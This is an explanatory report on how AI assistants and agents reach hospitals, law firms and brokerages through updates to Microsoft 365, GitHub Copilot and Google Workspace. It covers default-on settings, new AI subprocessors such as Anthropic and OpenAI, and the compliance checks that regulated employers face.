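# AI agents that arrive through software updates in hospitals, law firms and financial firms

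## How office software gains AI agents, and what regulated employers must check first

Many hospitals, law firms and brokerages subscribe to office software for email, word processing, file storage and meetings. The supplier runs it on its own computers and keeps updating it. In recent years suppliers have used these updates to add first chat assistants, which answer questions and draft text, and then AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as searching files, editing documents or sending messages, with little human input. A customer can therefore find an agent in a product that it reviewed and approved before the agent existed.

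Microsoft 365, the suite that contains Word, Outlook and Teams, is a convenient example because Microsoft publishes long guides to how it changes the product. Its AI assistant is Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each customer organization has a tenant, its own partition of the cloud service with separate users, data and settings. An administrator is a person in the organization who can change settings for the whole tenant. Some of those settings protect data. Sensitivity labels mark files and emails, for example as "confidential", and software is meant to handle them accordingly. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules stop labeled or sensitive content from going where it should not.

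### How the software changes after purchase

All tenants share one service. Microsoft explains in its change guide for customers that running specific versions for specific tenants would be impractical, so a hospital cannot stay on last year's edition of the online service. Most new features are on by default, so they are active unless an administrator switches them off (an opt-out). A feature that is off by default must be switched on before anyone can use it (an opt-in). In a version of the guide that was online in April 2025, Microsoft said that it offered no "default off" option and that very few customers used the switches it did provide. Customers may have liked the features, or they may not have had time to look at them.

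A new Microsoft 365 feature goes first to its developers, then to the rest of the Microsoft 365 division, then to all Microsoft staff, then to customers who have volunteered for early releases, and finally to everyone else. A preview is a version that the supplier may still change or withdraw. At general availability, the supplier considers the feature finished and supports it. Microsoft previews AI features through an opt-in program called Frontier. It says that customers can safely enroll users from production tenants, the ones in which staff do their real work. But Office Watch, an independent newsletter, warns in *Microsoft Rewrites How Microsoft 365 Updates Are Delivered* that Frontier features are unsupported and not for production use. Microsoft itself describes the features as subject to change, which is reason enough for a hospital to keep patient data away from them.

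Programs installed on a computer, such as the desktop version of Word, follow a different schedule. There the customer picks a release channel, which decides how often new features arrive. Microsoft describes three:

- Current Channel, the default, delivers features as soon as they are ready, usually every month.
- Monthly Enterprise Channel delivers them on the second Tuesday of each month. Copilot updates can come to this channel ahead of the usual timeline, once everyone on Current Channel has them.
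- Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel delivers them in January and July. Microsoft recommends it only for machines that run without a person at them, or for specialized work that needs extensive testing first.

All three channels were still in use in July 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced routine updates to them and said customers whose programs update automatically did not need to do anything. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2025) interpreted an earlier reorganization of the channels as a way to get AI features to customers, and get paid for them, as soon as possible. Microsoft said the reorganization was meant to "streamline updates and align with customer needs".

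### How administrators hear of a change

Microsoft tells administrators about upcoming changes through a notice board called the Message center, where each notice has a number beginning with MC. Its long-standing commitment was to give 30 days' notice of major updates that required action. Major updates include new services that arrive with their default settings turned on and changes to where a service stores data.

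In April 2026 Microsoft began to replace that arrangement, starting with Copilot. Barber (2026), who manages the work at Microsoft, wrote in *Modernizing Change Management for Microsoft 365 Customers* that AI was moving faster than traditional change management could support, and listed the 30-day posts as part of the old model. Accounts differ on how much notice customers will now get. In the April entry of *What's new in Message center*, Microsoft promises "launch-day announcements instead of early notifications". Jain (2026), in *How Microsoft Is Modernising M365 Change Management*, a blog post for a company that sells software for tracking such changes, cites a webinar with Microsoft staff that gave the notice as one week before release. Administrators should plan for launch-day notice, the shorter of the two.

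The notices now also state whether a feature is opt-in or on by default, and include a compliance section on how AI interacts with customer data and how the change affects DLP. One administrator complained under Barber's post that the notices read as AI-generated and don't explain how a change will affect people. Barber replied that AI helps draft the notices and that a person reviews every one.

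Customers who need more time can choose deferred release. In notice MC1282306, Microsoft (2026) offered to hold back eligible major features for 30 days and committed to honoring that choice for Copilot features from late May 2026. Microsoft's *Release options FAQ* lists the limits. Deferral covers only major features that Microsoft has marked as deferrable, and a customer cannot defer one of them and accept the rest. The 30 days begin with the worldwide rollout. A tenant-level change may reach all users at once, whatever the customer chose. Customers therefore have to choose a 30-day delay in advance, whereas they used to get 30 days' warning automatically.

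### Four kinds of change

The word "update" hides differences that matter to a reviewer. Four kinds of change account for most of the trouble.

- The supplier installs a new app. An icon appears on staff computers, and no data need go anywhere until someone opens it. The reviewer has to ask who may use the app, and what it can reach once they do.
- A new company processes the data. The screen may look exactly as it did before, while the text that a user types now goes to an AI model run by a subprocessor, a second company that processes a customer's data on behalf of the supplier the customer has a contract with. The reviewer has to ask whether the customer's contract reaches that second company, and where it does the processing.
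- A chat assistant gains the ability to act. It used to write a draft for a person to send, and now it can send.
- Staff connect an outside tool. An employee links a transcription service to a work calendar, or pastes a letter into a public chatbot. The supplier of the office software has changed nothing, so no notice appears, and the administrator may learn of it only from network logs.

A single release can combine several of these. A new agent may arrive as a new app and run on a subprocessor's model.

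### Reading an email and answering it

Suppose a client emails a law firm to ask whether a hearing has moved, and an AI assistant summarizes the email for the paralegal who opened it. If the summary is wrong, the original is still on the screen, and the mistake stays inside the firm unless the paralegal relies on it.

Now suppose the assistant becomes an agent. It files the email in the client's case folder and replies that the hearing is on Tuesday.

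Employers first need to check the assistant's permissions. The assistant only needed to read one mailbox to summarize email. To file and reply, it also needs the right to write to the firm's document store and send mail in the paralegal's name. The paralegal already has both rights, so the firm may never have decided whether software should use them. In a July 2026 notice, Microsoft described its own agent for administrators as able to "perform actions according to the administrator's existing permissions". Such an agent has the same permissions as the person but uses them faster.

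Record-keeping is also difficult, because the reply is a message from the firm, which may have to produce it years later and explain who or what wrote it. If the agent put the email in the wrong client's folder, the firm's file is wrong too, and a log that shows only the paralegal's name will not help anyone find out why.

The client may miss the hearing because of the agent's reply, which raises the question of who is responsible. The paralegal never saw the reply, the administrator left a setting as the supplier delivered it, and the partner in charge of the case did not know the setting existed. Professional rules generally hold the firm and its lawyers accountable whatever the software did, so firms have good reason to decide beforehand who checks what the agent sends.

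An AI assistant that only reads files can still expose confidential information. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organizations. One interviewee gave the example of an AI analysis that revealed what a colleague earns by combining material the user was technically allowed to see. An agent with the same access could also send the result to someone.

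### What each employer must settle first

A hospital in the United States must find out whether a tool will handle protected health information (PHI), the identifiable patient health data that the federal law HIPAA protects. If it will, HIPAA requires the hospital to have a contract with the supplier, called a business associate agreement (BAA), before the supplier handles any PHI. The hospital also needs a risk analysis, its own written assessment of how that data could leak, change or become unavailable.

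A law firm starts with confidentiality, the lawyer's duty to protect information about a client's case, most of which is routine. It must establish who outside the firm could see that information, whether the supplier keeps it or trains models on it, and whether the client has to agree. The firm will also want to know that the tool does not put privilege in doubt, which is the narrower right to keep certain communications between lawyer and client out of evidence.

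The main concerns for a brokerage, a firm that buys and sells securities for customers, are supervision and recordkeeping. Designated people must oversee what staff do and tell customers. The firm must also preserve its business communications for set periods and be able to produce them for regulators such as FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Before a tool drafts or sends anything, the brokerage must decide who supervises its output and check whether the firm's archive captures it.

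### An approval and its date

Hospitals, law firms and financial firms normally review new software in roughly the same order, though small firms combine some steps. For example, a clinic manager asks for a tool that writes up meetings and explains what it is for. The security team checks how the supplier stores data, who can log in and which subprocessors it uses. Lawyers negotiate the contract, including a BAA if patient data is involved. A privacy or compliance officer then carries out the risk analysis, tracing the data from the microphone to wherever the notes end up. Someone with authority approves the tool, often with conditions, such as no use in psychiatric consultations. Staff get training, and the tool goes live.

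Each of those steps describes the product as it stood on a particular date. The supplier filled in the security questionnaire about the servers and subprocessors it had that month. The contract lists services by name, and the training covered the buttons then on the screen. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) make the same point about compliance audits in *AI Trust OS*. They argue that evidence from one moment cannot reflect the continuous state of a live system, and that a change to the system can make the evidence inaccurate before the auditor reads it. They propose software that collects evidence continuously, which they have an interest in promoting, but their criticism of audits does not depend on that proposal.

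Microsoft argues against repeating the review for every product change. Its 2025 guide gives an example of 720 changes a year, in which a department that holds all of them back for evaluation could be 60 behind after the first month. It advises customers in healthcare and financial services to examine high-impact changes closely and let the rest through. This is sensible given the workload, since Jain puts the number of Microsoft 365 announcements at 2,000 a year, up from 1,500, or about eight every working day. But the approach depends on someone recognizing a high-impact change from a short notice, and the people best able to do that may not see the notice. On a list that Microsoft had online in May 2026, the Compliance administrator was among the roles without access to the Message center. An organization that knows of this gap can fix it by assigning that person a separate reader role.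 Even then, Microsoft's *Practical Scenarios* acknowledges that somebody often has to copy notices by hand into the system that the organization's change review board uses.

### Shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools or features used for work without the organization's approval or knowledge. The name comes from "shadow IT", an older term for cloud services that employees adopted without telling the IT department. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues define shadow AI as informal and unsanctioned use outside organizational controls. Bandara and colleagues focus on software developers who deploy AI systems without formal approval from the people meant to oversee them. Both definitions fit an employee who pastes a patient's letter into a public chatbot.

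Rules against unapproved software fit poorly when an approved product gains a feature that nobody has reviewed. An employee who clicks the new button is using software their employer provided, and has no reason to think it went unchecked. The supplier took the unapproved step by adding the feature, or perhaps the administrator did by leaving a default setting unchanged.

In the Australian interviews, people described suppliers "effectively turning [features] on" in products already in use, and mentions of AI "embedded in small text" in release information. One complained that suppliers "change the model whenever they want". Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues therefore treat unassessed features in approved systems as a separate way that AI ends up outside oversight, alongside public chatbots and tools that technically skilled staff set up themselves. Their evidence is what senior people said about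 their own organizations, and they caution that healthcare and finance may differ.

The same interviewees reported no shadow agents. They seem to have meant agents that staff might build in secret, and they may well be right about those. Agents that suppliers add to approved products are harder for them to rule out, since several had just said they struggle to tell when a supplier has added AI.

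## The Microsoft 365 Copilot app: installed unless an administrator opts out

On September 12, 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators in notice MC1152323 that it would begin installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on their organizations' Windows computers. It would install the app on computers with the desktop versions of Word, Excel and the other Office programs unless an administrator opted out.

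Microsoft created the app by renaming its older Microsoft 365 (Office) app, a starting page for finding and creating documents, as TechRadar noted in *Microsoft 365 Copilot will be automatically installed on 365 Clients in October*. Microsoft now describes the app as a single place for search, chat and agents. On computers that still have the older app, an update turns it into the Copilot version and may add functions. Some organizations had therefore already approved the app under its old name, when it had fewer functions.

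### Six versions of one notice

The Message center shows only the current text of a notice, so administrators cannot use it to see what Microsoft has changed. An online archive of the notices holds six versions of MC1152323.

| Date of version | What Microsoft announced |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Microsoft will start in early October and finish in mid-November. |
| November 19, 2025 | Microsoft moves the start to early December and the finish to mid-December. |
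| March 16, 2026 | Microsoft has temporarily disabled automatic installation. Copies already on computers stay there. |
| June 2, 2026 | Microsoft will resume in early June and finish by the end of the month. |
| June 4, 2026 | Microsoft sets out four stages. The first starts that day and the last should end on July 1. |
| June 15, 2026 | Microsoft gives mid-June as the start and mid-July as the finish. |

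The November correction came after the original period had ended. An administrator who had warned staff to expect a new icon in October would have heard nothing for weeks. Microsoft announced the June restart on June 2, only two days before it began, whereas the original notice had given about three weeks.

The last two versions are hard to reconcile, since one has the rollout under way on June 4 and the other has it beginning in mid-June. The early stages may not have installed the app on any computers. Three of the four were feature flags, which let a supplier turn on code that customers already have, and the other was a technical change to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reads a tenant's mail, files and calendars. Collab365's *Microsoft will auto-install Copilot app on business PCs again from June* counts June 4 as the restart.

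Microsoft blamed the March pause on "a technical issue" and did not elaborate. TechRadar had reported complaints from users about how the company pushed AI tools, but there is no evidence that those complaints led to the pause.

In the November version of the notice, Microsoft told administrators that they could opt out in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center. Since March, it has mentioned the opt-out but not where to find it. In the June version, Microsoft advises administrators to tell users about the change "to avoid surprises and improve adoption", which doesn't suit administrators who are still deciding whether to allow it.

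### How the app reaches a computer

At an online Microsoft event, an administrator asked whether the app would come through the Windows store, an Office update, a Windows update or "something else". The reply, on Microsoft's event page, began with where to find the setting. Microsoft's FAQ and deployment guide fill in the sequence:

1. The computer runs Windows and a commercial edition of the Office desktop programs, and it belongs to a tenant outside the European Economic Area (EEA).
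2. Its Office programs are on Current Channel or Monthly Enterprise Channel.
3. Those programs update to Version 2511 or later. That version came to Current Channel in early December 2025 and to Monthly Enterprise Channel in January 2026.
4. Within about seven days the app installs itself in the background, without interrupting the user.
5. An icon appears in the Start menu.

The third step shows that the November timetable could not have been right for computers on Monthly Enterprise Channel. Microsoft had promised to finish by mid-December, but those computers did not qualify until January.

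The app installs for everyone who uses a machine, which matters on a hospital ward where a dozen people share a computer. If one nurse had previously installed it for her own account, the automatic installation makes it available to everyone else who logs in. The app is not automatically reinstalled if a user removes it. Blocking the Microsoft Store, a common way to keep unapproved programs off work computers, does not prevent the installation, because the Office programs can install the app without the Store. The app can then update from Microsoft's own servers.

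An administrator can prevent the installation in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center, which Microsoft warns in its deployment guide is "not the Microsoft 365 admin center". The administrator opens Customization, then Device Configuration, then the Modern Apps settings tab, selects the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, clears the check box for automatic installation and saves. The setting covers the whole tenant, and changing it takes a minute for someone who knows where it is.

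The release channel also affected whether and when a computer got the app. Computers on Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel do not get it automatically, so a hospital that keeps its imaging workstations on that channel avoided it there without doing anything. Moving everyone to that channel just to block the app would be a poor choice, because staff would wait up to six months for every other new feature and Microsoft could later extend the installation to that channel. Monthly Enterprise Channel delayed the app by roughly a month, which gave administrators enough time to read the notice and clear a check box to opt out.

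Administrators can separately choose who gets Copilot updates later. *Enabling group support for M365 Copilot Release preferences experience* (2026), a Microsoft notice from the end of June, extended that choice from individuals to groups, so a hospital could give updates to its IT staff first and to its clinicians later. Microsoft does not list this option among the ways to stop the app from installing.

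### What the icon gives a user

Microsoft sells the full Microsoft 365 Copilot through paid per-user licenses, and Collab365 notes that the app does not activate the paid features for a tenant without them. A new Copilot icon therefore does not mean that an AI system can now read everything the organization has stored.

A lawyer with a paid license can ask what the firm agreed with a client in March and get an answer drawn from email, files and chats. The answer can use only material the lawyer could already open. Users without a license generally get Copilot Chat, which works mainly from the web and from whatever they type, paste or upload.

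In a notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft announced that from late July 2026 one component of the license would be the main control over whether a licensed user gets the Premium or a Basic version. The component's name includes "Graph-grounded chat", meaning chat that draws on the organization's own data through Microsoft Graph. An administrator can therefore buy licenses for a whole department and introduce the Premium version gradually.

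Administrators can also block Chat. Under a change that Microsoft (2026) described in notice MC1197289, Chat still appears in the app's menu for blocked users. They may not know it is unavailable until they click on it and see a message saying so.

Microsoft announced that two existing controls would stop restricting Copilot Chat in the mobile app between mid-August and late September 2026. The controls were a policy in Intune, Microsoft's system for managing devices, and a privacy setting called "Analyze content". Microsoft wanted people who could already use Chat on the web and on desktops to have the same access on their phones. If a clinic had used either control to allow Chat on desktops but not on phones, Chat became available on phones too unless the clinic had another block in place.

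Among staff without paid licenses, the main danger is that someone will paste a patient's letter into Chat. They could already do that in the app's web version, but an icon in the Start menu makes it more likely, particularly among people who had never looked for an AI tool.

### The compliance line

All six versions of the notice contain the same sentence: "No compliance considerations identified, review as appropriate for your organization." It had its own heading until March. In June Microsoft moved it to the end of a short list of things to do before the rollout.

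The first half of the sentence is defensible if it refers only to the installation, since installing a program does not send patient data anywhere. Microsoft also cannot know what rules each customer is under, because the same notice goes to hospitals and furniture shops. But the sentence gives no reasoning. An administrator cannot learn from it what data the app handles once someone opens it, or how sensitivity labels and DLP rules apply in the app, which Microsoft's newer notices are meant to cover. The sentence stayed the same for nine months, through a technical fault and a restart, so it is probably stock wording.

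The second half leaves the review to the customer. A hospital has to find out whether its business associate agreement covers the version of Copilot that its unlicensed staff will open, and whether its risk analysis considered shared computers. A law firm may have written its AI instructions when only a few partners had Copilot, but now every secretary has the icon. A brokerage has to check whether its archive includes Chat.

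These are ordinary questions, and an organization that has dealt with Copilot before may have answered them already. But a busy compliance officer who reads "No compliance considerations identified" has a good excuse to move on to the next notice.

### Why Europe was left out

Microsoft excluded customers in the EEA, which consists of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The exclusion depends on the tenant's location. In Microsoft's examples, a U.S. customer gets the app even on a computer in France, and a French customer is excluded even on a computer in the United States. The Paris office of an American law firm would therefore normally receive the app.

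Microsoft does not explain the exclusion in the notice, the FAQ or the deployment guide. TechRadar attributed it to "recent EU rulings" but named no ruling and quoted nobody at Microsoft.

Competition law seems to explain the EEA exemption somewhat better than privacy law does. European customers can still install the app from the Microsoft Store or from Microsoft's servers. Microsoft has only refrained from delivering it along with Office, and tying one product to another is a classic concern of competition authorities. The United Kingdom, which is outside the EEA, gets no exemption even though its data protection law is still close to the EU's. This explanation is an inference, and the exemption is not evidence that anyone has found the app unsafe for patient data.

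### GitHub Copilot: what happens to settings nobody has made

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and develop code, has its own product called Copilot, which writes and reviews that code. A brokerage with in-house developers may well pay for both Copilots. In GitHub's business plans, an administrator can enable or disable each feature and AI model, or leave the setting unconfigured.

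In less than a year, GitHub changed its default for unconfigured policies from off to on. In November 2025 GitHub (2025) corrected a fault so that when a company left a policy unconfigured, the feature would be disabled for the organizations within it, keeping it restricted until an administrator made a decision. On July 30, 2026, GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that newly released models would be on by default, and gave administrators 28 days to opt out. On September 24 it gave them the same 28 days for features, before the change on October 22.

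Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) has the fullest account of the September announcement. Administrators could enable the setting, disable it or let each organization decide, and it was enabled if they did nothing. The default applied to finished features, while previews stayed opt-in. It covered policies including automatic code review and MCP servers, which connect Copilot to outside tools and data. In *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, the consultancy Convective advised customers never to leave the MCP setting to a default because it has the widest reach. Convective sells help with such settings, but the advice is good because a hospital's developers could use MCP to connect a coding tool to a patient database.

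October 22 was less of a deadline than the headlines suggested. Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot's defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026) described it as the start of a gradual change and found that the policy was still listed as inactive in GitHub's documentation that day. Three days later, the feature policy was still listed there as becoming active "soon". Administrators who missed the date still had good reason to check their settings.

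GitHub's method has some advantages over Microsoft's. It keeps every explicit choice that an administrator has made, and a banner in the settings counted the policies that nobody had configured, so customers could see how much was about to change. GitHub also excluded the more sensitive models from the default. According to *Global model policy generally available* (GitHub, 2026), these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and models that require data retention. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 arrived in November, GitHub (2026) kept it off for business customers until an administrator enabled it. A law firm that has promised clients that no outside company will keep their data would want models that require data retention to stay off by default.

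A new supplier does not get the same treatment. According to Digital Matters, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had already been turned on by default for organizations that never changed the model policy. GitHub wrote in August that it was considering requiring administrators to set the overall model policy themselves, so that it would reflect a deliberate choice.

### Gemini in Google Workspace

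Google Workspace, the main rival to Microsoft 365, includes Gmail, Drive, Docs and Meet. In January 2025, Google began including its Gemini AI features in ordinary business plans, so customers did not have to buy them as an extra. Google lists Gemini features in these services as on by default. According to a 2025 Google guide, the separate Gemini app, a chatbot, is also available by default to licensed users over 18.

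How precisely a customer can control this depends on its plan. The switches for individual services come with the Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus editions and some education plans, so a small practice on a cheaper plan has fewer options. In Lireo's *Google Workspace Admins May Need to Contact Google Support to Enable Options*, the owner of one small account reported that Gemini appeared in Gmail in mid-January 2025 and began inserting phrases into messages, and that the administrator's console had no option to turn it off. This is one customer's account from the first weeks, and Google may have improved the controls since.

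Even when Gemini is off in one service, it can still use that service's data from another. For example, Google says a user in Gmail can ask Gemini about a file in Drive even when Gemini is off for Drive. A law firm could easily turn Gemini off for Drive and wrongly believe it had protected its case files. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* describes a separate setting that lets administrators choose which services can contribute data to Gemini's answers. Gemini uses only content that the user already has permission to view.

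Google has also overridden settings that administrators chose during a trial. In *Turn Workspace apps in Gemini on or off (Beta)*, it announced that the feature connecting the Gemini app to Workspace data would be on by default from the end of April 2025, regardless of the earlier setting. Administrators who had turned the feature off had to do so again to keep it off, which they could do before the release.

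Like Microsoft, Google sets different defaults in different places. Its "smart features" must be on before the Gemini app can use Workspace data. They are off by default in the EEA, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to a 2025 guide from Google. For organizations based in Europe or Japan whose administrator has not chosen a setting, Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization* describes a pop-up in Gmail that asks each user to decide. In a hospital, that would leave the decision to individual nurses and doctors while they are reading email.

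## New AI suppliers switched on inside Microsoft 365 Copilot

During 2026 Microsoft also changed which companies process what people type into Copilot. Users were much less likely to notice this change than the arrival of the Copilot app, which put an icon on the screen.

When the product was still called Copilot for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's privacy documentation said that prompts, the data they retrieved and the answers stayed "within the Microsoft 365 service boundary". The AI models came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but Microsoft ran them on Azure, its own cloud platform. A hospital that approved Copilot on that basis now has a product that can also send the same material to OpenAI's own systems and to Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

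### Anthropic: from opt-in to default

Microsoft added Claude to Copilot in September 2025 as an option that an administrator had to turn on, accepting Anthropic's own commercial terms. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* quotes Microsoft's statement at the time that its customer agreements did not apply to the arrangement, and neither did its commitments on data location, auditing, service levels and copyright. The blog concluded that Microsoft had rushed the feature out.

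On December 8, 2025, Microsoft announced in notice MC1193290 that Anthropic had become its subprocessor. A new setting was due in the admin center that day, and it took effect on January 7, 2026. Microsoft set the default by location and type of customer:

- For most commercial tenants, Anthropic was on.
- For tenants in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which consists of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, it was off.
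- Tenants in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for governments had no setting at all, because Claude was not available there. Microsoft said that the models did not yet have certification under FedRAMP, the U.S. government's security program for cloud services.

Microsoft had expected Claude to be widely available by the end of January in Researcher, an agent that compiles reports. It later moved the date to the end of March, according to the change history in cloudscout.one's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences* (2025). An administrator who missed January 7 may therefore have had some weeks left before anyone could use Claude in Researcher.

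Administrators could turn Anthropic off before or after the deadline, but at first only for all users at once. In late April 2026, Microsoft began letting them assign a supplier to particular users or groups. Until then, a hospital could not give Claude to its finance office without also giving it to its clinicians.

### What happens to a prompt

Suppose an analyst at a hospital in Ohio opens a staffing workbook in Excel and asks Copilot why overtime rose in March. Copilot combines the question with data from the workbook and anything else it retrieves, and sends it all to an AI model.

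The text stays on Microsoft's systems if Microsoft runs the model on Azure, but if the analyst has chosen Claude, the text goes to Anthropic, including the nurses' names and hours. *Data Risks*, a January analysis for Directions on Microsoft (Berry, 2026), reported that Anthropic did this processing mostly in Amazon's and Google's data centers and mainly in the United States. Copilot then shows Claude's answer in Excel. Encryption protects the text on the way there and back, but the model has to work on a readable version.

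The analyst does not always choose the model. Microsoft says that Researcher can write a report with one company's model and have another model improve it, and that Copilot Cowork, its agent for tasks across the Office programs, uses Anthropic's models. The administrator's setting is therefore a better control than telling staff not to pick Claude.

The hospital's contract with Microsoft covers this processing, in particular the Product Terms and the Data Protection Addendum, which sets out how Microsoft must handle customers' data. The hospital has no contract with Anthropic for this processing. Anthropic may use the text only to provide the service Microsoft engaged it for. Microsoft's promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims also applies.

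Microsoft's promises about data location did not apply to Claude. The most important of these is the EU Data Boundary, a contractual commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA. The boundary goes further than the law requires, but it has exceptions. For example, Everywan's *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot* points out that it does not cover customers who have bought Multi-Geo, an option for storing data in several regions. Microsoft left Claude outside the boundary when it made Anthropic a subprocessor. It also excluded Claude from its promise to process Copilot data within particular countries, which a footnote had already limited to models hosted on Azure OpenAI.

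### OpenAI models run by Microsoft and by OpenAI

Copilot has long used OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's new role as a subprocessor changes who runs them. Under the older arrangement, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft runs the models and OpenAI never receives the customer's data. Under the new one, OpenAI runs them on its own infrastructure and Microsoft supervises OpenAI by contract.

*OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor* (Jain, 2026) reports that Microsoft added OpenAI to its public list of subprocessors on June 23, 2026. Microsoft told administrators on July 9 in notice MC1422074, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026). The new setting was off that day, but Microsoft would turn it on for "eligible customers" on July 24 unless an administrator had acted. To keep OpenAI out, an administrator had to select "No users". Anyone who checked in the second week of July and didn't look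 again could have wrongly believed at the end of the month that the setting was still off.

Jain found another notice, MC1421915, in which Microsoft described the same setting as opt-in. She thinks Microsoft sent it to customers with stricter compliance needs or special licensing agreements. She cites no statement from Microsoft for this, but Microsoft divided its customers in a similar way over another Copilot setting that spring. Administrators therefore have to check their own firm's setting and cannot rely on what colleagues at other firms have heard.

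Microsoft's contract covers less for the models OpenAI runs than for those Microsoft runs. Microsoft applies its usual terms "except as otherwise disclosed", and Jain lists the exceptions in Microsoft's documentation. OpenAI's infrastructure is not certified under HITRUST, a security standard common in American healthcare. It also has no attestation for handling payment card data and no SOC 1 Type 2 report, in which an auditor tests controls that matter for customers' financial reporting. A hospital or brokerage that listed one of these documents in its approval of Copilot does not have it for OpenAI's part, though this doesn't show that OpenAI's systems are insecure.

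Users may not be able to tell whether they are using OpenAI's version of a model or Microsoft's. Microsoft displays an indicator when Claude is in use, but Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, could not establish how the model menu would distinguish the two versions. GPT-5.6, the first model offered with OpenAI as a subprocessor, was also due on Azure, though not necessarily in every part of Copilot. A customer who refuses OpenAI as a subprocessor therefore loses some speed and choice but can still use OpenAI's models.

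| Models | Who runs them | Main contract | EU Data Boundary | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's | Inside | On |
| OpenAI-run models | OpenAI | Microsoft's, with exceptions | Inside, with exceptions | On for eligible customers since July 24, 2026 |
| Most Claude models | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Outside until December 2026 | On for most commercial tenants outside Europe since January 7, 2026 |
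| Claude models that require data retention | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Data may leave the customer's region | Off everywhere |

A prompt can be processed outside Europe even if the model is inside the EU Data Boundary. Under "flex routing", which took effect on April 17, 2026, Microsoft can send Copilot requests from EU and EFTA tenants to the United States, Canada or Australia when its European data centers are busy. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* reports two notices about it, one with the setting on and one with it off. Microsoft told the Dutch news site Tweakers that large companies, schools and public bodies might have it off. *OpenAI becomes a subprocessor in Microsoft 365*, by the Dutch Microsoft partner Wortell, advises European customers to check flex routing separately from the OpenAI setting, because turning off one does not affect the other.

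### What applied in Europe in May 2026

Two Microsoft notices from April 2026 appear to contradict each other about whether Claude would be on by default in Word in the EU, EFTA and the UK. In MC1269241, which itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces, Microsoft told customers there that Claude would be on by default in Excel and PowerPoint from May 4, and in Word from the summer. In MC1296489, dated April 30, Microsoft said Claude would be off by default in Word.

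Both were correct, because they described different settings. MC1296489 concerned the tenant-wide setting from January, which covers Claude throughout Copilot and was still off in Europe. MC1269241 introduced a narrower setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint only. A European tenant could therefore be in one of three positions:

- If an administrator had turned on the tenant-wide setting for everyone, staff could use Claude throughout Copilot, including in Word once that feature arrived in the second half of May.
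- If the tenant-wide setting was off and the apps-only setting was on, Copilot could use Claude in Excel and PowerPoint from May 4, as far as Anthropic had capacity. Word was to follow in the summer.
- If both were off, Copilot did not use Claude as a subprocessor at all.

According to Microsoft, the apps-only setting was on by default for tenants created after March 25, 2026. Microsoft told older tenants to check the Message center. The setting was also on by default for those that received notice MC1269241 ("enabled by default for your tenant"). Everywan notes that Microsoft does not publish which older tenants started with which default, so nobody outside the company can say how many European customers this affected.

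Some advisers read the rules differently. schneider.im described the tenant-wide setting as a prerequisite for running Claude in any app. Everywan leaned toward the same reading because Microsoft's documentation warns that customers lose access to Claude if they have not enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor. That warning appears in a note about the end of the old opt-in and was probably meant for customers who had relied on it. The prerequisite reading would also leave the apps-only setting with no purpose, because administrators cannot change it while the tenant-wide setting is on, and it would have no effect while the tenant-wide setting is off.

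A German clinic could have left Anthropic off in January and still had Copilot send a spreadsheet outside the EU Data Boundary in May. In MC1269241, Microsoft made no exception for administrators who had deliberately turned off the tenant-wide setting. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* rightly warned customers not to assume that Claude was simply on or off.

### Europe's default changes in December

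In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026), who runs Copilot at Microsoft, announced on November 5 that the company would process Claude requests from EU and EFTA customers inside the boundary by the end of the year. Lamanna wrote that Claude was off by default for these customers and promised more details later.

On December 9, 2026, Microsoft will turn Claude on by default for all users in EU and EFTA tenants where no administrator has made a choice, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). It will also retire the apps-only option. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) explains that customers who use that option will move to "All users" unless they choose something else first. A firm that had accepted Claude only in apps such as Excel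 would then also have it in Copilot's chat and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Lamanna's announcement covers the EU and EFTA but not the UK.

Microsoft will respect an explicit refusal, but an administrator who checked the setting in the spring, found it off and left it that way has not recorded one. Microsoft treats that customer as having no preference, as GitHub does with unconfigured policies. Administrators can still turn Claude off after December 9, but staff may already have used it by then.

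### A better contract, and a company nobody chose

Microsoft argues that customers now get a choice of models under one set of commitments. This is a clear improvement for those who opted in to Claude in 2025. They had a separate agreement with Anthropic and none of Microsoft's protections, and can now hold Microsoft to its own contract. Microsoft also requires subprocessors to pass a security and privacy assessment and says it continues to monitor them. Office 365 for IT Pros, which had criticized the 2025 launch, welcomed the new arrangement, and its author planned to turn Claude on because he liked its results in Researcher.

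But most of this argument depends on comparing the new terms with the old opt-in, which customers could ignore. A brokerage that never opted in sent nothing to Anthropic through Copilot in 2025. For that brokerage, the January change added Anthropic as a recipient of its data, and the better contract only limited the added risk.

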